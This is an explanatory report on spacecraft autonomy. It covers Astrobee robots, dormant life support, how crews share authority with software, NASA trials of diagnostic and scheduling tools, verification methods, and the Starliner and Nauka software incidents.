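SpaceRef describes a later test in which two Astrobees worked independently in separate modules for the first time, with astronauts aboard. One, Bumble, collected mapping data while the other, Queen, took a panoramic picture. In another test, an Astrobee listened to the station's equipment for sounds that might reveal a fault, while an astronaut observed.

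Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Astrobee*, give the fullest record of Astrobee's work, covering six years and more than 165 sessions. Ground operators worked over 1,200 hours on these sessions, and astronauts took part in about 220 of those hours, so the robots worked without the crew about 82% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can save astronauts' time, but the 82% figure does not measure how often the robots succeeded, and ground operators monitored every flight.

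Astronauts still had to adjust the lighting, move equipment out of the way and sometimes vacuum dust from the air intakes. They might also have to retrieve a robot that was stuck or lost. Navigation was the hardest technical problem, because people kept moving things and the robots' maps went out of date. In recordings of 12 activities, the original navigation software twice misjudged the robot's position by more than 1.5 metres, while its replacement never did. An empty station might be easier to navigate, since nobody would be moving the cargo.

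The robots also needed repairs. Honey, one of the three Astrobees, went back to Earth in October 2021 with a corrupted memory card and did not return to the station until August 2023, partly because of the pandemic. Queen went back to Earth in June 2023 after a hardware problem. Two repair trips in six years are too few to estimate a failure rate for a future robot, but they are a reason to carry a second robot or design the first so that another machine can repair it.

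Alexandrov and colleagues made many of Astrobee's parts replaceable by astronauts, which made the robot larger, heavier and more complicated. They concluded that they should have made only a few large assemblies replaceable. That approach should also suit a repair robot, which would have fewer connections to undo, although each spare would be heavier.

Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) describes a test in which machine learning helped the Astrobee robot plan its routes. A trained model generated an initial route, which the route planner used to work out the final one. Banerjee, one of the researchers, says in TUN's *AI Helps Free-Flying NASA Robot Navigate the Space Station* that this made planning 50 to 60% faster. The team tested 18 routes, each with and without the model. Operators in Houston sent the commands, the obstacles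 were virtual, and astronauts only set up the test and cleaned up afterwards.

Faster planning would help a robot respond to a leak but would not enable it to repair one. Alexandrov and colleagues propose using a free-flying robot with an array of ultrasonic microphones to find leaks. As the robot moved, software would narrow down where the hissing came from. They present this as a concept, so it does not yet show that the method works.

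The caretaking project focused on abilities Gateway would need, but NASA (2022) explains that it did not include building Gateway's robots. Work on that station has stopped, which removes the most definite future use for the robots. Astrobee continues as a research platform. In 2025 NASA chose the company Arkisys to operate it, and the first activity for an Arkisys customer took place that November.

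### What idleness does to life support

Life support can deteriorate even while it is switched off. Microbes grow in water left in tanks and pipes, and the films they form can clog the plumbing. Badger and colleagues propose leaving the water system as dry as possible, but Williams-Byrd and colleagues warn that life support may be hard to make dormant once it has held water. Flushing it takes supplies and the crew's time, and is harder in weightlessness. A new habitat could travel to Mars dry, so the difficulty would begin when its first crew left.

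A single dose of disinfectant may not protect a water tank for long. Suppose it kills 99.9% of the microbes and then stops working, and the survivors double once a day. After ten days there are about as many microbes as before, because ten doublings multiply their number by 1,024. A lack of food would eventually slow their growth, but not necessarily before they had formed biofilms. For an absence of 500 days, either the disinfectant has to stay active in the water or the ship has to keep adding more.

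Williams-Byrd and colleagues also suggest periodically pumping stored water through filters and using ultraviolet light on surfaces. All these measures require working pumps, sensors and supplies throughout dormancy. The alternative is to let the water deteriorate, then flush the system and reprocess the water before the crew returns. That takes less work during dormancy, but whether the ship can still clean its pipes becomes clear only at the end. Badger and colleagues recommend a study to choose between the two approaches.

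Loose water damages electronics and lets microbes grow on the walls, which would make the cabin harder to restore. The life-support design that Badger and colleagues examined had no way to detect and clean up loose water automatically. Software could predict where condensation would form and warm that area, but it could not remove water that was already there.

Williams-Byrd and colleagues list other problems that come with age: valves that stick or leak as their seals deteriorate, lubricants that break down and coolant whose chemistry changes. Sensors may need recalibrating, which is hard without a person to supply a sample of known composition. Running fans and valves occasionally can show whether they still work, but it adds wear and cannot renew a worn seal.

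Evidence about restarting life support comes mostly from stations where a crew did the work. Skylab's crews found reactivating the station much harder than one flight controller's description suggests: "only a little more complicated than when you come back from vacation". Williams-Byrd and colleagues report that every job took longer than expected and that frequent calls from mission control slowed the astronauts further. While disinfecting the drinking-water system, the last crew left a valve in the wrong position. The disinfectant went into the waste tank, and the crew lost an hour.

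Software might avoid that mistake by checking the valve's position before starting the flow. But Skylab was never empty for as long as two months between crews, so its restarts are weak evidence of how a water recycler would work after 500 idle days. A direct test would run a recycler on real waste water, shut it down as a departing crew would, leave it untouched for the full period, and then restart it remotely. Engineers could do this on the ground for much less than the cost of a flight, but they would still need a test in orbit to learn how trapped water and gas behave in weightlessness.

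## How a small crew works with the software

When a spacecraft's software finds a valve in the wrong position, it can move the valve itself or only warn the astronauts. Letting the software do more alone saves a small crew time but gives them fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

### Who decides and who acts

Wu and Vera expected software to take over some of mission control's work, such as monitoring, with little input from the crew. For other work, software would help astronauts make decisions and follow procedures. Several arrangements between a pure aid and full automation divide authority between the crew and the software. The right one depends on how much time is available and how much harm a wrong action would do.

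| Arrangement | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hours are available, or the choice depends on people's priorities | Choosing which experiment to give up after a power loss |
| Software acts after approval | Minutes are available and a wrong action could be dangerous | Closing a breaker that may have tripped because of a short circuit |
| Software acts unless stopped | Minutes are available and a wrong action is easy to reverse | Starting a spare fan |
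| Software acts and reports | Only seconds are available, or nobody can respond | Disconnecting equipment that has short-circuited |

Asking the crew to approve an action is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than the wait causes. If a proposed action has a chance *q* of being wrong, the crew catches a share *c* of wrong actions, and a wrong action causes harm *L*, approval prevents *qcL* of harm on average. For example, if 5% of proposals are wrong, the crew catches 60% of those, and a mistake wastes 20 hours of work, approval saves an average of 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes, per proposal. If the crew catches only 10%, it saves 6 minutes. This estimate leaves out the time the crew spends reviewing proposals and the good ones it rejects.

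When a decision is urgent and dangerous to get wrong, the software can take a reversible step first, such as leaving a suspect breaker open and moving its equipment to another power supply. This gives people time to decide about the breaker.

Letting people stop an action helps only if they can respond in time. A ten-minute warning is useful to an astronaut who is awake, but not to a controller on Earth, whose reply could take more than 44 minutes. Software should therefore not treat silence from Earth as consent unless the warning period is long enough for a reply to arrive.

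Ground controllers can still help a distant crew. Parisi and colleagues argue that the ground will always have more people and expertise, so controllers should work on any problem slow enough to allow an exchange of messages. Vera proposes a similar division, in which onboard systems automate as much as is safe and controllers handle everything that isn't urgent. The astronauts make observations and deal with situations the software cannot handle.

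### The Deep Space Habitat experiment

In May and June 2012, NASA tested how crews and controllers worked together with a communication delay, and whether better software helped. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the experiment, which took place in the Deep Space Habitat, the Houston mock-up where NASA also tested its fault-diagnosis software.

Four crews took part, each made up of a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. Eight controllers supported them from a separate room. In each run, the crew had two hours to complete 12 activities, including repairing a laptop, testing soil for the plants and checking for meteoroid damage with an outside camera.

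Some runs were uneventful. In others, a valve stuck open after 30 minutes and a power converter failed 45 minutes later. In a third group, one crew member acted out a medical emergency. The one-way communication delay was 1.2 or 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for an asteroid, or 300 seconds for Mars.

Each crew first worked much as ISS crews do, with voice communication, simple limit alarms and procedures in static documents. They later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with four additions:

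- text messages between the crew and the ground
- the ACAWS software, which diagnosed electrical faults and recommended procedures
- electronic procedures that kept track of the current step and could send commands
- a shared display that let controllers follow the crew's progress through those procedures

Frank later said the software included planning tools, but none of these four additions was an automatic planner. The experiment mainly tested help with communication, procedures and faults.

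After each run, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10, with 3 or less counting as satisfactory. With the older tools, the crews' average rose from 3.25 at a delay of 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds. With the new tools, it fell slightly as the delay increased and came close to the satisfactory range.

The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). But averaged over both delays, the new tools had no significant effect on the crews' workload. The evidence therefore suggests that the tools helped when the delay was long, not that they reduced workload in general.

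The benefit was clearer for coordination, which both crews and controllers found significantly easier with the new tools and significantly harder at the longer delay. With the tools, they also spent less time communicating, even after Frank and colleagues converted text messages into equivalent speaking time. One crew member finished the procedure that ACAWS recommended before the ground confirmed it was the right one.

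With the new tools, some controllers found it easier to follow the crew without asking questions, but others had more to watch because conversations were now split between voice and text. Workload ratings for the four busiest controller positions were lower, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The new tools did not help crews finish more activities. Crews completed about one fewer activity at 300 seconds than at 50, whichever tools they had. Frank and colleagues think people had enough spare capacity to finish their work by trying harder. Participants rated the simulation's realism 3.1 out of 5 on average, and many said the habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft.

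The sample was also small, with five runs for each combination of delay and tools. The results for the Moon were unusable because the effect of the delay could not be separated from the effect of training. The crews always used the older tools first, so they had practised the two-hour schedule before they tried the new ones. Practice could explain a general fall in workload, though it less obviously explains a fall mainly at the longer delay. Because the crews received all four tools at once, the experiment cannot show how much the diagnostic software contributed.

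Later experiments on communication delays left large gaps. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA’s Human-Systems Operations*, reviewed 22 papers that reported 32 sets of results. Twenty-eight sets used one-way delays of between 30 seconds and 22 minutes. Only one used a delay typical of the Moon, and that experiment involved air traffic controllers and drone pilots. Four papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, but all four used five minutes, so none tested whether a team could solve a problem with a delay of 22 minutes each way.

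### Seven months with a water analyser

The ISS trial of 2014 and 2015, in which HyDE and IMS monitored a water analyser, involved real equipment and real faults. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes how astronauts took over some of the ground's work for the analyser, which measures organic carbon in the drinking water, and for the station's 23 support laptops.

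The astronauts used the software 22 times over seven months. Each week they recommended what the analyser should do two weeks later, such as test a sample or run a calibration. After each test, they judged whether the water and the machine were normal and, if not, what to do next. The software displayed its own answers, along with graphs, diagrams, procedures and short training videos.

Frank and colleagues chose the two systems as representative of equipment that a future crew might have to manage. They describe the laptops as non-critical but don't say that they chose the systems because the risk was low. The choice also limited the danger, because a bad recommendation about next month's water test leaves time for correction, and controllers were still making their own assessments. Giving the crew and untried software sole charge of the station's cooling would have been much riskier.

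On the analyser, the software was counted as successful when its plans matched the activities the controllers requested and its findings about faults matched what controllers and specialists judged had really happened. The laptops produced dozens of alerts, but nobody had a reliable record of which ones were real problems, and the astronauts seldom used that part of the software. The published 88% success rate therefore covers only the analyser.

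Frank and colleagues call the 88% the combined performance of the crew and the software. It matches the lowest of the five scores, that of the learned anomaly detector IMS, and isn't an average of the crew's and the software's separate results.

| Task | Correct overall | Correct when something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crew judges whether the analyser is normal | 14 of 15 (93%) | 3 of 4 |
| Scheduler recommends activities | 28 of 31 (90%) | – |
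| IMS detects unusual behaviour | 52 of 59 (88%) | 5 of 7 |
| HyDE detects a fault | 59 of 59 (100%) | 4 of 4 |
| HyDE also identifies the cause | 57 of 59 (97%) | 2 of 4 |

The right-hand column is more useful for judging how the system would perform in an emergency. The specialists considered 7 of the 59 tests abnormal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 88%, with 52 correct results. Unlike that detector, IMS caught 5 of the 7 problems, but it also raised 5 false alarms.

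HyDE, the model-based program, detected every fault but misdiagnosed half of them. In one case it attributed a high temperature to the analyser's chiller, but a failure elsewhere on the station had warmed the cabin, and HyDE had no cabin temperature data. In the other, the cause was a bad container of buffer solution, a fault the model didn't include.

The trial also had a clear success the first time an astronaut used the software to examine a bag of water. The analyser had stopped because the bag was underfilled, and the astronaut found the cause and called the ground with the correct next step. Earlier cases of the same failure had taken several rounds of questions and answers, which would be slow with a long communication delay.

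The diagnostic programs ran on a computer aboard the station, but the trial still depended on people on the ground, who extracted the analyser's activities from the crew's schedule and sent them up. One of the scheduler's three errors occurred because they had not sent the activities. The programs sometimes took six times as long to run on the station as in ground tests.

The trial covered a small part of running a spacecraft. The two systems produced 183 data items, compared with about 170,000 for the whole station, and the astronauts spent at most ten minutes a week managing them. The trial is good evidence that busy astronauts can use such tools on a familiar machine, but it provides little evidence about whether four people could manage dozens of systems at once.

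### Astronauts who schedule their own day

Planners on the ground normally fix an astronaut's schedule in five-minute steps, and any change in the last six days beforehand needs formal approval. *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*, by Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues, describes five sessions between December 2016 and July 2017 in which one ISS astronaut instead used a program called Playbook to drag activities from a list into a timetable on a tablet. Playbook put a red outline around any activity that broke a rule.

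The first three sessions were for practice and increasingly large changes. In each of the last two, the astronaut planned a whole day. The first plan still broke a rule. One activity would fit only if the astronaut also moved several others, but Playbook could only show where a single activity was allowed to go, so it marked every position as forbidden. The second plan broke no rules.

A test with one astronaut over two full days is enough to show that self-scheduling is workable, but it created a lot of work for people on the ground. Planners picked quiet days, entered the rules, ranked the activities and contacted everyone whose support the astronaut might need. The astronaut also had to finish each plan two days early so that ground staff could approve it. Astronauts on a Mars mission would gain little from scheduling their own work if dozens of people on Earth still had to adjust to every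 change.

Later tests used HERA, a sealed habitat in Houston where volunteers live as if on a space mission. In one series of missions, each crew had 75 minutes to plan one day for the whole team. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) concludes that, with suitable software aids, a crew can produce a complex schedule in less than an hour.

Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez tested self-scheduling aids in *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*. Participants with the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer rules, but the study involved only 16 people on four missions, and neither difference was statistically significant. The aids may well help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

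On other days, the volunteers received a finished schedule and could move some of the activities. Marquez reports that they moved about one in four. About half of the changes moved an activity by 30 minutes or less, and about a third by 10 minutes or less. Often they were updating the schedule to match what they were already doing.

This suggests that a planner like the one in NASA's simulated habitat could check the rules and produce a workable day, and the astronauts could then move activities without asking anyone, as long as the new schedule still satisfied the rules. Building each day's schedule from scratch would take a crew member an hour, which is a lot for a crew of four.

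### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out a general objection to dividing work this way in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which tends to include the hardest. People then spend most of their time watching for rare failures, a task they do badly. Their skills fade without practice, and when the machine does fail, they have to take over a situation they have not been following. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training people.

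This problem seems especially likely on a long spaceflight. At the station's average rate, a crew would face about five urgent anomalies in three years. If the software handled all the easier faults, the astronauts might go for months without diagnosing anything and then have to solve a problem the software could not.

In one worrying case from the analyser trial, HyDE misdiagnosed a bad buffer container as an empty sample bag and recommended checking for leaks. The astronaut recommended the same check. But the water in that test came through a hose, so an empty bag could not have been the cause. The astronaut may have reached the same conclusion independently, and one case cannot establish a habit. Still, it shows that a person and a program can agree on the wrong response, so their agreement is not always a second source of evidence.

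Neither the habitat experiment nor the analyser trial measured whether people lost skill, but aviation has better evidence. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Those tasks are closer to what a Mars crew would have to do in an emergency.

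Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of a similar effect in doctors who used AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to help find growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. But the doctors had used AI for only a few months, and a Mars mission would last about three years.

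The objection is therefore strong, but it doesn't mean the crew should do everything by hand, because four people would not have enough time and would make mistakes of their own. The better responses try to keep the crew able to disagree with the software.

Training is the most direct response. Suppose the software makes two recommendations a month that the crew has to check, and 5% are wrong. In three years the crew would see 72 recommendations, about four of them wrong, or one for each astronaut, which is too little practice at spotting errors. A monthly exercise in which the software was wrong half the time would add 18 wrong answers. Astronauts could also write down their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, at least when there is no hurry, so that it doesn't influence them.

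Explanations can help if they give the crew something to check. In the analyser trial, the software hid two of the measurements that IMS used. Frank and colleagues concluded that the crew should be able to see all the data behind a warning. When the warm cabin caused HyDE to make a wrong diagnosis, notes elsewhere in the software listed a warm cabin as a possible cause of high temperatures. Showing that alternative beside the diagnosis would have given the astronaut a reason to check the cabin.

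Vera lists what flight controllers consider in such decisions: how soon the fault will take effect, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several problems share a cause, and which signs would confirm the diagnosis. An explanation that covered these points would be more useful than a general statement of confidence. But a fluent explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

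The crew also needs a way to stop the software. Vera lists the ability to inhibit autonomous actions among the technologies a Mars mission still lacks. Suppose dust repeatedly causes a smoke detector to shut off the ventilation. The astronauts should be able to block that response without disabling the detector or the rest of the fire protection. The block should expire after a set time, because the crew might forget it and be left without that response in a real fire.

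An inhibit control protects the crew only if they can tell when to use it, which takes the same knowledge Bainbridge expected people to lose. Training matters most of the three responses because the other two work poorly without it.

### Medical and language-model assistants

Language models might help a crew with what Wu and Vera call "unknown knowns", cases where the necessary information exists but nobody recognises the pattern. Wu and Vera reported in 2019 that the tools then available could solve only problems similar to earlier ones. Today's models are far more capable, but they would still have to work with a tired crew and incomplete data.

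Medicine is an obvious use, since a crew may have no doctor, or its doctor may fall ill. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that NASA and Google were developing a medical assistant that could use speech, text and images. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, reviewed its work on three simulated cases and rated its assessment and treatment plan as 88% likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

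These scores are encouraging for an early prototype, but three cases are too few to estimate how often the prototype would make a dangerous mistake. The test also scored the assistant rather than an astronaut using it to treat someone. The prototype ran on Google's cloud service, so the test did not show that it could work without a link to Earth.

Flank pain would be a good case for a fuller test because it is a common symptom of a kidney stone, the emergency in which crews used the new tools during the 2012 habitat experiment. Researchers could give some crews the assistant and others only written procedures, cut off contact with the ground, and compare the crews' diagnoses and treatment. They should include cases in which the assistant is wrong, to measure how often the crew notices.

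Other assistants have already reached orbit. In April 2025 Meta and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced Space Llama, a language model that runs on a computer aboard the ISS. It is meant to help astronauts find answers in technical documents without a connection to Earth. That summer, astronauts on Tiangong began using an assistant called Wukong AI, according to China's Xinhua news agency. One part runs on the station, and another on the ground does more detailed analysis.

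Both are evidence that a language model can operate on a space station, but much weaker evidence that it gives good advice in an emergency, because neither announcement included error rates from astronauts' work. Wukong AI also uses a ground system for its more detailed analysis, which would arrive late or not at all on the way to Mars.

The computer aboard limits which model a crew can use. A model stored at four bits per parameter (a number learned in training) takes up about half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while one with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes and a powerful server with ample electricity and cooling. During a power or cooling failure, that server might be among the first things the crew had to switch off, just when they most needed the model's advice. A small model on a battery-powered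 laptop would be a useful backup, even if its answers were less reliable.

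## Why it is hard to show that the software is safe

A crew can stop software from making a mistake only if someone notices in time. When the software acts within milliseconds, or nobody is aboard, engineers have to find its mistakes before launch. Testing finds many of them but cannot cover everything that might happen, and mathematical proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in flight.

### More combinations than anyone can test

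The vehicle system manager in NASA's simulated empty habitat controlled 13 electrical loads, each either on or off, which allows 2^13, or 8,192, configurations. Faults can also occur together, and *n* possible faults form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table compares the habitat test with two larger cases that Frank reports: a later version of the habitat with 24 loads and the Orion fault model with 5,000 faults.

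| | Habitat test | Larger cases |
|---|---|---|
| On-off loads | 13 | 24 |
| Configurations | 8,192 | 16.8 million |
| Faults in the model | 159 | 5,000 |
| Pairs of faults | 12,561 | 12.5 million |
| Time to test every pair for one hour | 1.4 years | about 1,400 years |

The habitat team ran eight scenarios.

Engineers don't have to test every configuration. If each problem involves only two loads, seven well-chosen configurations of the 13 loads are enough to include every on-off combination of every pair, because each configuration covers 78 pairs. Faults are harder to combine in one test. A test with dozens of simultaneous faults would not resemble a real emergency, and the first few faults might hide the rest. Timing adds more cases, because a second fault can occur during the recovery from the first or three weeks later, and the right response may differ.

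Vera notes that response procedures are "one failure deep", meaning that each deals with one failure and relies on the rest of the spacecraft to work. In 2013, the procedure for restarting the station's cooling pump relied on a valve that was broken, and controllers had to improvise. A planner can improvise to some extent by combining actions it already has. But NASA's engine-burn tests for Gateway did not test this ability, because the backup engines always worked.

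### How many successes would be enough

Suppose the software has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough successes that software with *p* = 0.001 would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

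The software must therefore complete about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts 21 days, the period NASA required Gateway to operate without ground contact, 3,000 trials take about 172 years. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,700. If engineers then corrected the software, strictly speaking they would have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

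A failure chance of 1 in 1,000 per three-week period is not a very demanding target. A station that was empty and out of contact for nine months of every year would go through 13 of these periods a year and have about a 12% chance of at least one failure in ten years.

By the same formula, the habitat's eight successes are consistent with a chance of failure as high as 31%. Even that figure assumes that NASA drew the scenarios at random from everything that might happen, but the team chose them.

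Forty spacecraft would need a little over four years to accumulate 172 years of operation, provided they all ran the same manager in similar conditions. But the 40 or so NASA missions that use the core Flight System share only the underlying framework, so their record provides evidence about how programs exchange messages and very little about how a manager makes decisions.

*Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, calls for American space agencies to document and share more of their anomalies, and for a safe environment in which to develop and test autonomous systems. Shared records would help engineers choose realistic faults, and a safe test environment would let them see what the software does when it fails, but neither would supply 3,000 periods of real operation.

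### What simulation can replace

With 1,000 copies of a simulated spacecraft running in parallel, 3,000 periods of 21 days would take 63 days, or less if the simulations ran faster than real time. Running many simulations is a good way to find errors in the software's logic, especially those that appear only after a rare sequence of events.

Dabney and colleagues describe how Gateway's team planned to test the software. Engineers would start from reference scenarios, such as a visiting craft's arrival, and randomly vary the measurements and conditions in each one. They would also test values at the edges of the permitted ranges.

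But the result applies only to the simulated spacecraft. If engineers are 99% sure that the simulator includes everything that matters, the 1% chance that it doesn't could add as much as 1 in 100 to the chance of failure. That is ten times the target, and more runs on the same simulator would not reduce it.

Tests with real flight computers and equipment remove some of this uncertainty, but they run in real time and few sets of hardware exist, so engineers cannot run thousands of 21-day trials this way. They can instead use these tests to check that the simulator predicts what real equipment does, and then run the thousands of trials in the simulator.

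### Contracts between components

For Gateway, NASA planned to combine testing with mathematical checks. In these checks, a contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

A power controller might guarantee to switch off the least important equipment within one second of a shortage, assuming that the vehicle system manager has sent it a ranking of the equipment in the past five minutes. The manager must guarantee to send a ranking at least every five minutes. Engineers can check each component against its own contract of assumptions and guarantees, and then check that another component guarantees each assumption.

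Gateway's developers had only simplified module managers to test with. Dabney and colleagues expected contracts to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of surprises when developers integrated the complete versions.

Gateway's team also used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. The program checks safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as two controllers commanding the same switch, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as power returning after a circuit trips.

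Suppose the manager will not allow a tripped circuit to be reset until the air monitor reports that it is healthy. If the air monitor gets its power from that circuit, it cannot report and the circuit stays off forever, which engineers call a deadlock. Ordinary tests can miss the deadlock if the monitor reports just before the trip in every test. A model checker finds it by trying every order of events.

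The model has to be simple because each switch or possible fault it includes doubles the number of states. With 13 switches and 159 possible faults, there are 2^172 combinations, or about 6 × 10^51. Contracts help here too, since engineers can check a small model of each component instead of one model of the whole spacecraft.

### Checks that continue in flight

Dabney and colleagues argue that verification should continue for as long as the system operates, particularly when people cannot step in for long periods. They describe several levels of checking aboard the spacecraft:

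- The simplest compares current values with rules.
- The next looks at recent history, which reveals trends and reduces false alarms from noise.
- A third projects the current trend a short way ahead.
- The most ambitious would explore every future that could follow from the present state, but they judge this impractical because of the computing it needs.

Fixed rules can also flag working equipment as faulty. On SpaceX's first operational crew flight, in November 2020, the readings from three propellant heaters were out of range. The heaters were working, but engineers had set the limit too cautiously. People on the ground worked this out during the flight. Without their help, the spacecraft might have shut down working heaters.

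*Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* describes how the team wrote contracts for a monitoring program called R2U2. During flight, R2U2 would receive telemetry and report whether each contract still held, and the vehicle system manager would respond to those reports. Researchers have proved that R2U2's reasoning engine evaluates its formulas correctly. The proof is valuable, but engineers still have to choose the right formulas and a safe response when one fails. The 2023 abstract calls the early results encouraging, but they were never tested in flight on Gateway because it never flew.

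### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a model applies to the spacecraft only if the program matches the model and the engineers wrote down the right requirement. The proof's assumptions also have to hold in flight, and monitors can only partly check that they do.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) presents a method for verifying robots made of separate software modules. To reduce computation, the method's monitors check what each module guarantees but not what it assumes. When a guarantee fails, the monitor identifies the module, but the cause may be an unmet assumption about something outside it. Software that responded by restarting the module could leave that cause in place.

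Monitors also cannot fully check some assumptions. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) explains that a contract may assume something about the outside world, while the program has access only to its own inputs. A monitor that checks those inputs will therefore miss some violations. In the 2013 cooling failure, for instance, a monitor given only the computers' calculated valve position could have confirmed a false assumption about the valve.

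### Components that learn from data

A contract for a battery controller can be a single rule, such as never using more than 30% of the stored energy. A contract for a learned anomaly detector would have to define every set of readings that a failing pump might produce, and engineers who could write that definition would have little need for a learned detector.

Engineers can measure the detector's error rate on recordings instead, but the statistical limit still applies, and the recordings must resemble the flight. A new spacecraft has no flight recordings. Retraining the detector is also harder to check than an ordinary software change. When a programmer edits one function, engineers can often work out which others depend on it, but retraining may change the detector's output for any input, so they have to repeat all the tests.

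A more promising approach is to surround the learned component with software that engineers can verify. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the equipment while the equipment stays within safe limits, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over before the equipment leaves them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines this architecture with contracts, so that several components together can guarantee a property of the whole system. The proof has to cover the limits, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex one.

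*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes a related check for small uncrewed satellites. Before an AI system's decision takes effect, a monitor compares it with rules based on orbital mechanics. The monitor has to finish within a few milliseconds on a processor that uses less than a watt.

This approach suits planning particularly well because checking a schedule is much easier than finding one. To check the habitat's schedules, a program would only have to add up the power of 13 loads in each of 24 periods and apply the other rules. It could do this whether the schedule came from a solver, a language model or a person.

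Diagnosis is harder to check, since no simple calculation can confirm that a pump has failed rather than a filter. Using a checker also requires a safe alternative for when it rejects a decision. Keeping the old schedule may be safe when nothing urgent is planned, but doing nothing is dangerous when an engine burn is due.

### Starliner's wrong clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first test flight in December 2019 with nobody aboard. It was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, but a coding error made it do so too early, nearly 11 hours before launch according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020). After separating from the rocket, the capsule followed the wrong part of its timetable and missed an engine burn.

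Boeing's controllers tried to command the burn themselves. *Boeing's Starliner Mission Flops Due To A Broken Clock* (Cowing, 2019) reports that a gap between relay satellites delayed the command until it was too late to reach the space station. NASA also found that radio interference had intermittently blocked commands. The capsule had to return to Earth after two days.

The clock error led engineers to review the rest of the flight software, and they found a second error. Starliner drops its service module, which carries most of its thrusters, before re-entry. The software needs one map of the module's thrusters and valves while the module is attached to the capsule and another after it separates, and the second map was wrong.

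A software error on Boeing's Starliner test flight could have caused the discarded module to hit the capsule, send it tumbling or damage its heat shield, according to Insurance Journal's *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test* (2020). A Boeing vice president conceded that the company would not have found this error if an earlier one had not occurred. ClickOrlando (2020) reported that engineers issued the correction about two hours before landing.

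Via Satellite (2020) reported NASA's conclusion that action from the ground had saved the spacecraft in both cases. Without contact with the ground, Starliner would therefore probably have been lost. A crew might have noticed the missed burn and fired the engines by hand, but they would have had little chance of finding the wrong valve map before it did harm.

This case is evidence more of poor testing than of the limits of testing. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Boeing had tested the mission in segments and sometimes used stand-ins for the flight computers. A continuous test from launch to docking would have taken more than a day, but the programme's manager told SpaceNews that a test running only to the first burn would have exposed the clock error. The review team listed 61 corrective actions, including end-to-end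 tests on more realistic simulators.

### Nauka's thrusters

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the ISS. About three hours later, its thrusters fired and turned the whole station. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) quotes the Russian explanation that a brief software failure triggered a command to back away from the station. The head of the Russian space agency suggested that "a human factor" might have played a part, according to DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch*.

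The station's software responded first, detecting the drift and firing thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021). Controllers then switched to the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship, which had more leverage. They could not command Nauka itself because they had not yet set up a command link through the station, and the module would not pass over a Russian ground station for about 70 minutes.

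Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes. EarthSky reports that NASA's flight director did not know why, while Smithsonian Magazine states that the module ran out of fuel. The station had turned about 540 degrees and was out of control for 47 minutes in all.

It is uncertain whether an isolated station would have survived. Nauka's thrusters would presumably have stopped anyway, since nobody on the ground stopped them, and the first response was automatic. However, people chose to bring in the Progress thrusters, and the station might have spun faster without them. A vehicle system manager could have made the same choice if its designers had planned for thrusters firing against each other. But it could not have switched off Nauka, because it would have had no command link either.

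### Starliner's return without its crew

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the ISS, five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward or fully control its attitude. According to New Space Economy, the crew flew by hand while controllers recovered four of the thrusters with test firings. The capsule then docked.

Engineers mainly suspected a Teflon part that swelled when the thrusters got hot, restricting the flow of propellant. They could not predict how much use would bring the problem back, so NASA kept the two astronauts on the station and sent the capsule home without them. Before the capsule left, mission managers and flight controllers updated its systems with information for an uncrewed return (NASA, 2024).

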